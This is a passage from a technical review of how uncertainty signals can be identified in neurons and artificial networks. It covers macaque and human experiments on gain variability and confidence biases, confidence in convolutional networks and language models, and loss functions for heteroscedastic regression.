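Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, looked for a source-invariant signal in single neurons of anaesthetised macaques. They recorded from V1 and V2, the first two visual areas of the cortex, while showing the monkeys moving stripes whose orientations were scattered around a central one. They made the central orientation more uncertain by widening the scatter across five levels and by lowering the contrast from 100 to 33 percent. Combining the two gave ten kinds of stimulus, each shown at 16 orientations.

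Their candidate signal was the unsteadiness of a neuron's firing. In their model, a neuron fires λ spikes on average, with the random variation of a Poisson process, in which the variance equals the mean. A gain with an average of 1 also scales the response up or down from one presentation to the next. If K is the number of spikes and σ_G is the standard deviation of the gain, then

Var[K] = λ + σ_G²λ².

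For one example neuron, σ_G was 0.10 at high contrast and 0.25 at low contrast. At an average of 20 spikes, those values would give variances of 24 and 45.

Hénaff and colleagues estimated uncertainty from how much information about orientation each neuron's responses carried. Across the ten kinds of stimulus, this estimate had a correlation with gain variability of 0.90 for the example neuron and a median of 0.49 over all neurons. The ratio of variance to mean showed no consistent relation with uncertainty, because it also depends on how strongly the neuron fires.

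Neurons whose gain variability rose more at the lowest contrast also tended to show a larger rise at the widest scatter, with a correlation of 0.69 between the two increases across neurons. This is evidence against separate groups of neurons for contrast and scatter.

The paper does not show that equal uncertainty produced equal gain variability, and its F statistics suggest that it did not. An F statistic grows with the share of the variation that a factor explains. In the analysis of uncertainty, F was 189 for scatter and 48 for contrast; in the analysis of gain variability, it was 33 for scatter and 94 for contrast. Scatter therefore explained about four times as much of the variation in uncertainty as contrast did, but only about a third as much of the variation in gain variability. A decoder that learned to infer uncertainty from gain variability using only changes in scatter would probably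 overestimate the uncertainty that low contrast causes.

The mechanism proposed by Hénaff and colleagues gives another reason for caution. Their model divides each neuron's response by the summed activity of neighbouring neurons, and this divisor is slightly noisy. When the neighbours are less active, the same noise makes the gain vary more. Low contrast and wide scatter both reduce the neighbours' activity, so a signal that only tracked that activity would respond to both. Lippl and colleagues cite the experiment as a demonstration of source invariance, but it is fairer to say it shows partial invariance to two causes that share a side effect.

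The analysis also did not test whether gain variability stays the same when the orientation changes, because it fitted a single value to all 16 orientations. Walker and colleagues mention a related result by Orbán and others, who found that the variability of neurons' electrical potential changed mildly with orientation when the contrast stayed fixed.

### The same picture with the uncertainty removed

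An experimenter can keep the suspicious visual feature and remove the uncertainty instead of adding causes. The dot clouds in the first section needed this control.

Dekleva, Ramkumar and colleagues (2016) faced the same problem in *Uncertainty leads to persistent effects on reach representations in dorsal premotor cortex*, where two monkeys reached for unseen targets on a circle. A set of lines, five for one monkey and ten for the other, appeared around the target's position, either close together or widely scattered. When the lines were scattered, the monkeys generally relied more on what they had learned about where targets usually were. Neurons in the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, also became more active, especially those that preferred directions away from the planned reach.

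As a control, Dekleva and colleagues added a line of a different colour, marking the target's true position, to half of the trials with scattered lines. The picture was otherwise almost the same, but the monkey learned to follow the coloured line and made much smaller errors. Neurons that preferred the direction opposite to the reach were more active only when the target's position was uncertain, so the scatter of the lines alone cannot explain their increased activity.

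The control consisted of three sessions with one monkey. The coloured line also made the task easier and success more likely, so the comparison does not separate uncertainty from difficulty or from the expectation of a reward. Dekleva and colleagues did check whether reaction time or reaching speed explained the effect. They selected trials so that the usual differences in both between the conditions reversed, and the effect remained.

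The researchers also tested whether the activity followed the uncertainty of the reach or only the weight that the monkey gave to the lines. The two often varied together from session to session, so the researchers drew 1,000 subsets of 18 sessions from one monkey's data. In almost every subset, the activity of the opposite-direction neurons correlated better with the uncertainty than with the weighting. When the uncertainty and the weighting were nearly unrelated, the activity no longer correlated with the weighting. This gives some support to source invariance, because the uncertainty of the reach depended on both the scatter of the lines and the monkey's experience of earlier targets.

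### What the uncertainty is about

Feature specificity requires a signal to stay the same when something irrelevant becomes more uncertain. Hénaff and colleagues found evidence of this in a second experiment, which compared images of textures, such as water and flowers, with unstructured noise. Neurons in V2 respond selectively to texture, unlike those in V1. In V2, gain variability was higher for the images without a definite texture. The median increase was 0.063 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a tenfold rise, which is about 16 percent if the scale is logarithmic. In V1, the median increase was zero. The signal of uncertainty about texture appeared only where neurons encoded texture, although the effect was small.

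In many tasks, the input leaves more than one thing uncertain. Bang and Fleming (2018), in *Distinct encoding of decision confidence in human medial prefrontal cortex*, separated two kinds of uncertainty while scanning people's brains. Participants watched moving dots and judged on which side of a reference direction the dots were moving. They varied the strength of the motion (the share of dots that moved together) and the distance between the direction of motion and the reference. Stronger motion makes the direction itself more certain, while a larger distance makes the choice of side more certain even if the direction is no clearer.

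| Motion | Distance from the reference | Uncertainty about the direction | Uncertainty about the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Large | Low | Lowest |
| Strong | Small | Low | Intermediate |
| Weak | Large | High | Intermediate |
| Weak | Small | High | Highest |

Bang and Fleming found that activity in the posterior parietal cortex and the ventral striatum varied with the reliability of the motion, while activity in the pre-supplementary motor area varied with the distance from the reference. Only activity in the perigenual anterior cingulate cortex varied with expected performance, which depends on both. Earlier work had proposed the other areas as sites of confidence. In experiments that change only the reliability or only the distance, all of these signals could look like confidence.

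Whether each signal counts as uncertainty depends on what the uncertainty is about. The cingulate signal is a candidate for uncertainty about the side, but not about the direction, because it changes with the distance even when the motion is equally clear. The parietal and striatal signals are better candidates for uncertainty about the direction. However, the experiment changed that uncertainty only by changing the strength of the motion, so these signals may track motion strength instead. Changing the uncertainty in a second way, such as with a briefer display, would help to distinguish the two.

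The quantity whose uncertainty a signal tracks can also change with the task. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Michael and others in which either shape or colour determined an object's category. A common signal followed uncertainty about shape when shape mattered and uncertainty about colour when colour mattered. It counts as a signal of uncertainty about the category but not about shape, because it stops following uncertainty about shape when the task changes. An experimenter who wants to test a network should therefore specify the quantity before choosing the comparisons.

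### Whether later processing uses the signal

In brain research, most evidence that an uncertainty signal is used is a correlation with behaviour. In the premotor study, neural activity differed more between the two levels of scatter in sessions where the uncertainty of the monkey's reaches also differed more. Bang and Fleming found that activity in the cingulate area also varied with the confidence people reported, both within and between participants.

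Such a correlation may reflect the reporting of confidence rather than the uncertainty itself. *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex*, a later study of confidence, describes a region at the very front of the brain whose activity consistently correlates with confidence reports. The region shows no activation in tasks where confidence varies but nobody is asked to report it.

A stricter test is to hold the input fixed and check whether the signal still predicts behaviour. If it does, the visible features of the input cannot explain the relationship. In a monkey experiment published in 2020, Edgar Walker and others found that even when contrast was constant, activity in V1 still predicted whether an animal would treat an image as uncertain. The 2023 review by Walker and colleagues recommends this method but warns that attention and other internal processes could still be confounders.

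Lippl and colleagues object that a monkey's impression of the contrast can vary from trial to trial even when the contrast on the screen does not. V1 neurons might represent that impression, and a later region might compute the uncertainty from it. A test with a fixed input therefore cannot replace a test with several causes of uncertainty. Nor can a test with several causes replace one with a fixed input, because source invariance in an anaesthetised animal does not show whether the animal would use the signal.

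Researchers can change the activations of an artificial network directly, which makes causal evidence easier to get. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave factual multiple-choice questions to Gemma 3 27B, an open language model from Google, and allowed it to abstain. They took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and calculated the difference between the average activations for the two groups. Then they added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model worked on other questions. The model abstained less when they shifted the activations towards high confidence and more when they shifted them towards low confidence.

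This is strong evidence that the model uses something in that direction of its activations, but it is less clear what the direction represents. Kumaran and colleagues had ranked the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the two groups differed in both. Confidence in the answer averaged 0.64 in the first group and 0.29 in the second, while confidence in abstaining averaged 0.12 and 0.27. The direction may therefore partly represent a tendency to abstain rather than uncertainty about the answer. A further analysis attributed most of the effect to confidence shifting between the answers and the option to abstain, but that measure also includes the tendency to abstain.

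A signal does not count as uncertainty just because the model uses it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) identifies a direction in Gemma 4 31B linked to the confidence that the model puts into words. This direction strongly predicts whether the model will abstain. Even after the researchers removed the part that overlapped with confidence calculated from the output probabilities, pushing the model along the remainder changed how often it abstained. Yet the direction for stated confidence is almost at right angles to the one that separates correct answers from incorrect ones, so it has little to do with whether the answer is right.

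### Signals that no single unit carries

The requirement that a signal ignore the mean seems to rule out any unit that also responds to the estimate. Applied to single units, it is too strict. Suppose one unit's activation is a = μ + σ and another's is b = μ − σ:

| Mean, μ | Standard deviation, σ | a | b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| 50 | 8 | 58 | 42 | 16 |
| 80 | 2 | 82 | 78 | 4 |

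Both units fail the variance-matched test because their activations change when the mean goes from 50 to 80. The difference between their activations passes the test and also responds to the standard deviation. This difference is a weighted sum with weights of 1 and −1, which define a direction in activation space. A direction can therefore be invariant to the mean even if no single unit is.

The premotor neurons are a real example of this. A neuron that preferred leftward reaches became more active with uncertainty when the monkey planned a reach to the right, but hardly changed when the monkey planned one to the left, so its response to uncertainty depended on the estimate. Across the population, however, uncertainty broadened the pattern of activity around the planned direction. Dekleva and colleagues interpret this broadening as a representation of the range of reaches that might be correct.

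An animal also needs a group of neurons to use gain variability quickly. Hénaff and colleagues found that the gain changes slowly, so a single neuron provides only one value per presentation, which is not enough to calculate variability. In a simulation with 250 neurons, they recovered the orientation from the average responses and the uncertainty from the variability across neurons. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) report another joint code in monkeys. Shortly before the monkey responds, parietal neurons that accumulate evidence for a choice also carry information about whether the choice is correct.

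The search method affects which kind of code researchers find. Walker and colleagues observe that studies that assume a joint code often find uncertainty in early sensory areas. Studies that look for any activity correlated with uncertainty more often find it further from the senses, such as in the prefrontal cortex. Searching a network's units one at a time can likewise miss a joint code.

*When sufficiency is insufficient* (Kalburge and Lengyel, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of representation by how much information a layer may contain besides the probability distribution over the relevant quantity. A strong representation contains only the distribution. The paper adds this requirement because a layer that merely copies its input would otherwise qualify. A weak representation contains other information too, but a linear reader can extract the distribution without it.

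The weaker standard can conflict with cross-decoding. Imagine a layer in which one unit encodes log s, the logarithm of the noise in the scale, and another encodes log n, the logarithm of the number of readings. The logarithm of the uncertainty is

log(s/√n) = log s − ½ log n,

so a linear reader with weights of 1 and −½ recovers it exactly, whatever the cause. A reader trained only on changes in noise would never learn the weight of −½, and would fail when the number of readings changed. It is debatable whether this layer represents uncertainty or merely contains the ingredients for calculating it.

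An intervention can show how the later layers use the two units. Doubling the noise while quadrupling the number of readings leaves s/√n unchanged, and the experimenter can imitate this by adding log 2 to the first unit and log 4 to the second. The output should stay the same if the later layers use only the combined uncertainty, but it will probably change if they use the noise and the number of readings separately. The experimenter has to choose the direction before the test, because a large layer almost always has some direction that fits a handful of conditions.

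### When the uncertainty is a fixed share of the estimate

Lippl and colleagues also describe a case where no choice of inputs can separate the uncertainty from the estimate. Suppose a system always treats its estimate of a distance as accurate to within 10 percent. An estimate of 10 metres comes with a range of 9 to 11 metres, and an estimate of 15 metres with a range of 13.5 to 16.5. The width of the range changes only when the estimate does, so a mean-matched experiment, which holds the estimate fixed, leaves no difference in width to measure. A signal of the width carries the same information as a signal of the estimate, and a later stage could work out the range from the estimate by applying the 10 percent itself.

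The measuring instruments in the first section had noise that was always a tenth of the mean, but an experimenter could break that link in the data by raising the noise at a fixed mean. Here the system itself creates the link, so it would still report the same 10 percent range for the noisier data, even if that range were far too narrow.

Lippl and colleagues therefore restrict their theory to systems that can represent different levels of uncertainty. The restriction makes the theory testable, but a system that fails the tests may still represent uncertainty of this rigid kind. In an artificial network, an intervention might reveal it if a separate unit represents the width. The experimenter could raise that unit's activation alone and see whether the network acts more cautiously at the same estimate. If one unit represents both the estimate and the width, raising its activation changes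 both, so the intervention cannot separate them either.

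## Difficulty and stimulus strength as rival explanations

Most systems do not tie their uncertainty so rigidly to the estimate. But raising the variance at a fixed mean also makes the task harder and the input stronger, as we saw in the task of guessing the sign of the next reading. A signal that tracks only difficulty or stimulus strength can therefore pass a mean-matched test.

An experimenter can rule out difficulty as an explanation by comparing a weak, consistent stimulus with a strong, variable one, matched for accuracy. In the sign-guessing task, μ = σ = 1 and μ = σ = 2 are such a pair. A signal that depends only on the probability of error is the same in both.

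Most experiments of this kind measure confidence, the probability that a person or network assigns to its own choice being right. If confidence follows accuracy, it should be equal in the two conditions. People will be less confident about the strong, variable stimulus if they give variability too much weight, and more confident about it if they give strength too much weight. Experiments have found all three results.

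### Lower confidence when the evidence varies

Boldt and colleagues made this comparison with the eight coloured shapes described earlier. Their 20 participants saw each set for 160 milliseconds, judged whether it was red or blue overall, and rated their confidence on a six-point scale from "certainly wrong" to "certainly correct". They were less confident when the average colour was clear but the shapes' colours varied than when the average was close to purple but the colours were similar, both after correct answers and after errors.

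Participants took longer over the clear but variable colours (680 against 649 milliseconds) and made fewer errors (11.9 against 14.9 percent). The difference in accuracy can't explain why they were less confident about the variable colours, since it should have made them more confident. The difference in speed might explain it, because people tend to be less confident after slow decisions. But errors took equally long in both conditions, and confidence after errors still differed. Boldt and colleagues also looked at the ten participants whose response times differed least. They were less confident about the variable colours, even though they made errors on 10.7 percent of those and 15.4 percent of the others.

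A regression then predicted each person's average confidence from accuracy, response time and the properties of the colours. Adding the variance improved the prediction, but adding the mean did not improve it significantly (p = 0.106 for its coefficient). When the regression contained only the mean and the variance, their standardised coefficients were 0.19 and −0.31, so the variance had the larger effect. However, the analysis fits up to five coefficients to only eight averages for each person, and a p-value of 0.106 is weak evidence that the mean has no effect of its own.

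The difference between the two conditions also doesn't show which one people misjudged. They may have given too much weight to variability or not realised how much a purplish average hurt their accuracy. A separate analysis of overconfidence supports the second explanation. Participants were relatively overconfident when the average colour was close to the boundary. Variance had no detectable effect on overconfidence, so their confidence fell by about the right amount when the colours became more variable.

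The 2025 reanalysis, *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, combined seven datasets with this design, including the one from 2017. Average confidence was 4.67 out of 6 for the clear but variable colours and 4.85 for the purplish but similar ones. Accuracy was 0.82 and 0.81, respectively. The effect is therefore reliable in this task, but it is less than a fifth of a point.

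Spence, Dux and Arnold (2016), in *Signal Variability Undermines Confidence in Visual Perception*, found an effect in the same direction with orientations instead of colours. They asked people to judge the average orientation of displays whose elements spread over different ranges, from 6 to 24 degrees on either side of the average. Performance was about 70 percent for every range, but people were less confident about the more variable displays.

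With moving dots, de Gardelle and Mamassian found no difference on average. Their 15 participants made two decisions in a row, one at each level of variability, and then said which was more likely to be right. Some people tended to choose the decision about the strong, variable motion and others the decision about the weak, consistent motion. These preferences were stable, with a correlation of 0.69 between sessions a week apart, and the regression weights for variability had a correlation of 0.80. The average weight was only −0.03 because opposite preferences cancelled out. An average over several trained copies of a network could hide similar disagreement, so an experimenter should also look at each copy separately.

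### Higher confidence when the evidence varies

Zylberberg, Roelfsema and Sigman (2014), in *Variance misperception explains illusions of confidence in simple perceptual decisions*, found that people reported high confidence more often when the orientations of the lines they saw varied more. Six people judged whether 60 short lines leaned left or right on average. The orientations came from a range about 11, 22 or 45 degrees wide. The researchers adjusted the average tilt for each range to keep accuracy near 67 percent, so the more variable displays also had a larger average tilt.

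A simple model explains how this can happen. Suppose a person receives one noisy impression x of the average tilt, chooses a side according to its sign, and feels confident if x is far enough from zero. With mean μ and noise σ, the log odds of a rightward tilt are 2μx/σ². This is 2x when μ and σ are both 1, and x when they are both 2, so an impression in the noisier condition has to be twice as large to justify the same confidence. The table shows how often the person would feel confident under three rules.

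| Confident if x is further from zero than | μ = 1, σ = 1 | μ = 2, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 in both conditions | 31% | 64% |
| 1.5 when σ = 1, and 3 when σ = 2 | 31% | 31% |
| 1.5 when σ = 1, and 4 when σ = 2 | 31% | 16% |

Accuracy is 84 percent in every case. A person who doubles the criterion when the noise doubles feels confident equally often in both conditions. Someone who leaves it fixed feels confident twice as often in the noisier condition, because more impressions are extreme, and someone who raises it too far feels confident half as often there.

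Zylberberg and colleagues measured how far each person adjusted to the noise. They assumed that people judge their confidence using a noise level of

σ_conf = w·σ_acc + (1 − w)·σ̄,

where σ_acc is the noise level implied by their accuracy and σ̄ is its average over the three ranges. A person with w = 1 adjusts fully and one with w = 0 does not adjust at all. The fitted values ran from 0.57 to 0.90, with an average of 0.74. For the group, the noise levels implied by accuracy were 0.045, 0.072 and 0.11 radians. Someone with those noise levels and w = 0.74 would treat the lowest as 0.053 and the highest as 0.101. Underestimating the highest noise level by only 8 percent, and overestimating the lowest by 18 percent, is thus enough to produce the effect.

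In a second experiment, 25 people used a continuous confidence scale and earned the most points when their confidence matched their accuracy. This time the design was mean-matched, with the same set of average tilts for all three ranges. Accuracy fell as the range widened, but confidence rose, especially when the average tilt was close to zero. Confidence therefore did not follow the probability of error.

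Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, varied contrast instead of the average. Their participants judged the average tilt of eight striped patches. In one condition the patches were faint but all had the same orientation. In the other they had high contrast, but their orientations varied with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The distribution of average tilts was the same in both conditions and accuracy was nearly equal, but people were more confident about the variable patches. Another 18 people could decline to answer in return for a 75 percent chance of "correct" feedback. They did so less often for the variable patches than for the faint ones.

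People should rely more on outside information when their own judgement is less accurate. Herce Castañón and colleagues tested this by telling participants in advance which direction of tilt was more likely. Participants relied on this hint more when the patches were faint, but less when their orientations varied, than they did when the patches were clear and had a single orientation.

In a further experiment, 23 people judged whether the variability was high or low, and they were right 76 percent of the time. Even on the trials where they were right, they relied on the hint less for variable patches than for faint ones, so failing to notice the variability is not the whole explanation. Herce Castañón and colleagues conclude that people allow for noise in seeing each patch but are blind to the noise that arises when they combine conflicting patches. A brain area that encoded the variability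 in this task would pass a mean-matched test without necessarily affecting confidence.

### The effect in convolutional networks

Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, looked for the effect in networks that process images by applying small filters across them. They used three architectures: a four-layer network that they trained from scratch, and two much deeper ones, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, which had already learned to classify photographs. For each task, they trained 25 copies of each architecture on 10,000 images and tested them at three levels of what they call stimulus energy. Raising the energy means strengthening a feature that makes the task easier and another that makes it harder at the same time. The networks had to say which way stripes were tilted in three kinds of image:

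- eight striped patches, where higher energy meant higher contrast and more varied orientations;
- two overlapping sets of stripes, where the network had to classify the stronger set and higher energy meant higher contrast in both;
- one striped patch, where higher energy meant higher contrast and more visual noise.

Accuracy was about 70 percent at every level. Confidence rose with energy in all three tasks and all three architectures.

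These networks compute their confidence from a number z, the output of the last unit. The sign of z determines the answer, and the probability of that answer is 1/(1 + e^(−|z|)). This formula is the same for every image, so unless the earlier layers reduce |z| when an image is variable, the network is like the person in the table with a fixed criterion.

Shekhar and Rahnev compared the outputs for clockwise and counterclockwise images. At higher energy, the means of the two output distributions were further apart, and each distribution was wider. The effects of these changes on accuracy cancelled out, so accuracy stayed the same, but more outputs were extreme and confidence rose.

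The researchers then varied contrast and variability separately in the four-layer network. Higher contrast moved the means of the two distributions further apart, while more variability moved them closer together and widened the distributions. Higher contrast narrowed the distributions in the first two tasks but widened them in the third, so its effect on spread depends on the image.

Overconfidence doesn't explain the effect, although the networks were badly overconfident, with average confidence above 0.9 in most cases. Shekhar and Rahnev reduced the overconfidence by temperature scaling, which divides every z by the same constant. In the four-layer network, average confidence fell from 0.968 to 0.737, but confidence still rose with energy. A single constant can correct average confidence without correcting it in each condition. For example, if accuracy is 70 percent in two conditions,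 confidence could be 65 percent in one and 75 percent in the other, which gives the correct average but leaves a 10-point gap between the conditions.

Some of the test images were also more variable than anything in the training data. In the eight-patch task, the spread of orientations ranged from 1 to 20 degrees in training, but the two higher test levels for the four-layer network were about 21 and 27 degrees. That network had no chance to learn how reliable its answers were at those levels. This can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50's confidence also rose, and its test levels were within the training range, between 17 and 20 degrees.

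Finally, Shekhar and Rahnev gave the networks a version of the colour task from Boldt and colleagues. At equal accuracy, people had been less confident when the average colour was clearer but the colours varied more, whereas all three architectures were more confident in that condition.

In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) found that the effect persisted in networks with a separate output trained to predict whether their answer was correct. Across 100 trained networks, confidence was higher for high-contrast, noisy images than for low-contrast, cleaner ones at equal accuracy. This happened with both handwritten digits and photographs of objects. In an orientation task where the networks could decline to answer for a small guaranteed reward, they declined less often when contrast and noise were both high.

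Webb and colleagues then used another network to summarise each training image in two numbers, and calculated how confident an ideal observer would be if it knew how these numbers were distributed in the training data. This observer showed the same effect. A network can therefore acquire it by learning the training data well, without any flaw in how it calculates confidence. The effect also depends on what varies in that data. According to the 2025 reanalysis, Webb and colleagues found that the networks' bias towards evidence for the chosen answer could disappear or reverse when they changed whether signal, noise or both varied during training.

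Kozyra, O’Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, explain how such a bias can arise from correct calculation. Suppose an observer has evidence x₁, …, x_k for k possible answers and chooses answer a. If every answer was equally likely beforehand, the probability that a is right is

c = e^(βx_a) / Σ_j e^(βx_j),

where β measures how much a stimulus raises the evidence for its own category. Differentiating c shows how strongly it responds to the evidence for a compared with the evidence for a rejected answer i:

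|∂c/∂x_a| / |∂c/∂x_i| = 1 + Σ_(j≠a,i) e^(β(x_j − x_i)).

With two possible answers, the sum is empty and the ratio is 1, so only the difference between the two pieces of evidence matters. With ten answers and equal evidence for the nine rejected ones, the ratio is 9. If the evidence for the chosen answer and for one rival then rises by the same amount, confidence rises too, even though the difference between them stays the same.

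Kozyra and colleagues tested this idea by training networks on between two and ten kinds of handwritten digit. They raised contrast and noise together to keep accuracy at 55 percent. The networks were more confident about the high-contrast, noisy digits, and the gap grew with the number of digits they had learned. The number of possible answers can't be the only cause, because Shekhar and Rahnev's four-layer network also showed the effect after learning only two categories.

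### Why the results point in opposite directions

The table summarises what changed in each experiment at roughly equal accuracy.

| Experiment | Judgement | What increased | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldt and colleagues | Average colour | Distance from the boundary, variance | Lower |
| Spence and colleagues | Average orientation | Range of orientations | Lower |
| de Gardelle and Mamassian | Direction of motion | Distance from the boundary, variance | No average difference |
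| Zylberberg and colleagues | Average orientation | Distance from the boundary, range of orientations | Higher |
| Herce Castañón and colleagues | Average orientation | Contrast, variance | Higher |
| Shekhar and Rahnev (networks) | Orientation, average colour | Contrast or distance from the boundary, variability | Higher |

One possible explanation is that people treat colours differently from other features. Shekhar and Rahnev suggest that people give less weight to extreme colours in the colour task, through a mechanism called robust averaging that the networks lack. A more variable set contains more extreme colours, so discounting them would leave people with less evidence and lower confidence.

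The 2025 reanalysis confirms that people average colours in this way. When a set was red on average, the hue of its bluest shapes affected confidence more than that of its reddest shapes, because the bluest ones were closest to the boundary. In a new experiment, 32 people classified the same purple sets, sometimes against blue sets and sometimes against red ones. The bluish shapes mattered more when the alternative was blue, and the reddish shapes mattered more when it was red.

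But robust averaging does not appear to explain the lower confidence. The reanalysis fitted seven models to the data. The best model overall included robust averaging, but predicted equal confidence in the two conditions of equal accuracy. The only models that reproduced the difference added extra noise to the confidence rating, and added more of it when the colours had higher variance. Adding this noise comes close to restating the finding, since the models don't explain why variable colours should produce it. Spence and colleagues also found lower confidence with orientations, so the explanation can't be specific to colour.

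Another possibility is that the kind of stimulus strength matters. Boldt and colleagues moved the average colour away from the boundary, which people can notice only by comparing the two. Herce Castañón and colleagues raised the contrast, which is visible without any comparison and may make people more confident directly. This could explain the difference between those two experiments, but not the difference between Zylberberg and colleagues and Spence and colleagues. Neither of the latter relied on contrast, and their ranges of orientations had similar total widths, about 11 to 45 degrees for Zylberberg and colleagues and 12 to 48 degrees for Spence and colleagues.

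The experiments also differed in feedback. Zylberberg and colleagues told participants after each choice whether it was right, as did Herce Castañón and colleagues. Boldt and colleagues gave no such feedback on the trials where they measured confidence, and neither did de Gardelle and Mamassian. It is hard to see why feedback would make people overconfident, but none of these experiments varied it alone, so it remains a possible cause.

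The model with a criterion for confidence can describe all the results. If people adjust too little to the noise (w below 1), they are more confident about variable stimuli, and if they adjust too much (w above 1), they are less confident. De Gardelle and Mamassian's participants would then include both kinds of people. The model does not predict which people or tasks will have a high w. De Gardelle and Mamassian suggest that w may depend on people's prior beliefs about how noisy their impressions are. That would fit the finding that a network's bias depends on its training data, but the experiments on people did not manipulate their prior beliefs.

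### What each comparison removes

The opposite results are a reason not to rely on the equal-accuracy comparison alone when testing a signal inside a network. The comparison rules out a signal that follows only the probability of error, but not one that follows stimulus strength, because strength is increased to compensate for the extra variability. When μ and σ both rise from 1 to 2, for instance, the average squared reading quadruples.

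An equal-strength comparison, such as μ = 2, σ = 1 against μ = 1, σ = 2, rules out stimulus strength as an explanation but not difficulty. Accuracy falls as the variance rises, so a signal that tracks difficulty also rises.

No pair of conditions in this task can equalise both and still differ in variance. Equal accuracy requires the same ratio r = μ/σ, and equal strength requires the same sum S = μ² + σ². Substituting μ = rσ into the sum gives

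σ² = S/(1 + r²),

so r and S together determine the variance. On a graph with μ on one axis and σ on the other, conditions of equal accuracy lie on a straight line through the origin and conditions of equal strength lie on a circle around it. For positive values, the line and the circle meet only once.

With a third variable, an experimenter can equalise both accuracy and one kind of stimulus strength. Zylberberg and colleagues could keep accuracy constant by changing the average tilt instead of the contrast. This ruled out a signal of contrast as an explanation for their result, but a signal of average tilt could still explain it. More generally, if two conditions differ in noise but not in accuracy, something else must compensate for the noise, and a signal may reflect that other factor rather than the noise.

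The experimenter therefore needs both comparisons, preferably with more than two means. A unit's activation could, for example, equal the input strength, μ² + σ², plus 22 times the probability of error. A linear probe could compute such a signal from any layer that contains both quantities.

| Mean | Activation at σ = 1 | Activation at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 1 | 5.5 | 11.8 |
| μ = 2 | 5.5 | 11.5 |
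| μ = 3 | 10.0 | 14.5 |

With means of 1 and 2, this unit looks almost exactly like a detector of variance. Its activation rises with σ at either mean and hardly changes with the mean at either σ. It also rises in both the equal-accuracy and equal-strength comparisons. The unit passes these tests because the fall in error probability between the two means happens to cancel the rise in strength. When the mean increases to 3, the error probability can fall much less but the strength keeps growing, so the activation at σ = 1 rises from 5.5 to 10.

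## Regression tasks in which the noise is known

In a regression task, a network learns to predict a number from its inputs. An experimenter who needs many combinations of mean and variance can generate the data artificially, using one rule for the mean and another for the noise. The experimenter then knows the correct variance for every input, which is rarely possible with photographs or text.

### One input for the mean and another for the noise

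A suitable task has two independent inputs, a and b, and the target

y = f(a) + s(b)·ε,

where ε is a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mean of y is f(a) and its variance is s(b)². Changing b alone gives a mean-matched comparison, and changing a alone gives a variance-matched one. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, illustrate their argument with a task of this kind, in which one input sets the mean and the square of the other scales the noise.

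The usual toy problems for heteroscedastic noise (noise whose variance differs from one input to another) have only one input. For example, *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) uses y = x·sin(x) + x·ξ₁ + ξ₂, where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are independent noise terms, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The noise in y has a standard deviation of 0.3·√(1 + x²), which rises from 0.42 at x = 1 to 3.0 at x = 10. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (Stirn, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar curve whose noise also grows with x.

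A probe for variance can do well on such a task just by decoding x, because the noise is nearly proportional to x. The network has to represent x anyway, since the mean depends on it. When the task has two inputs, a and b, information about a doesn't help the probe, because the noise is independent of a. The probe needs information about b, and whether b is useful to the network depends on how the network was trained.

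### What each loss rewards

Networks that only give an estimate m usually learn by minimizing the squared error. As in the first section, the average squared error is the variance plus the squared distance of the estimate from the mean, which here is s(b)² + (f(a) − m)². The best estimate is therefore f(a), whatever b is. Suppose f(a) = 2a and s(b) is 1 for half of the inputs and 3 for the other half. The lowest possible average error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and a network that never receives b can reach it by giving the estimate 2a. On a finite training set, a network could use b to memorize the noise in individual examples, but that does not help on new data.

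To learn the variance as well, the network needs a second output, v. Training then minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability density that a Gaussian with mean m and variance v gives to the actual target. Without its constant term, this loss is

L = ½ log v + (y − m)²/(2v).

The loss averaged over the noise is ½ log v + [s(b)² + (f(a) − m)²]/(2v). For any v, the best estimate is again m = f(a). The derivative with respect to v is then (v − s(b)²)/(2v²), which is zero when v = s(b)², so the best variance depends on b. In the example, the best prediction for a network without b is v = 5 everywhere, which gives an average loss of 1.30. A network that uses b predicts variances of 1 and 9, and its average loss is 1.05.

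In a network trained on the Gaussian likelihood, a probe should be able to read s(b) from the last layer before the outputs, at every value of a. In a network trained on squared error, b is available in the first layer and may fade in later ones. It can also persist, because the random initial weights mix b into many units and the squared-error loss doesn't specifically penalize keeping it. A successful probe on the likelihood network alone is therefore weak evidence that training on variance put the signal there, so the experimenter has to compare the two networks layer by layer.

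### Why the estimate can be worse where the noise is high

Likelihood training can also disturb the estimate. Its gradients are

∂L/∂m = (m − y)/v and ∂L/∂v = (v − (y − m)²)/(2v²).

An error at v = 9 therefore has a ninth of the effect on the estimate that the same error has at v = 1. This weighting is statistically sound when the predicted variances are right. If two readings of the same quantity have standard deviations of 1 and 3, their plain average has a variance of 2.5, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 reduce it to 0.9. *Halo* (2026) reports that letting the variance differ between inputs also improves the point estimates in time-series forecasting.

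Likelihood training has trouble when the network has not yet fitted the mean, because the predicted variance then absorbs the error. Seitzer and colleagues showed this with a sine wave, 0.4·sin(2πx), with constant noise of 0.01. Squared-error training reached the best fit in 100,000 updates, while likelihood training still had not fitted the whole curve after ten million.

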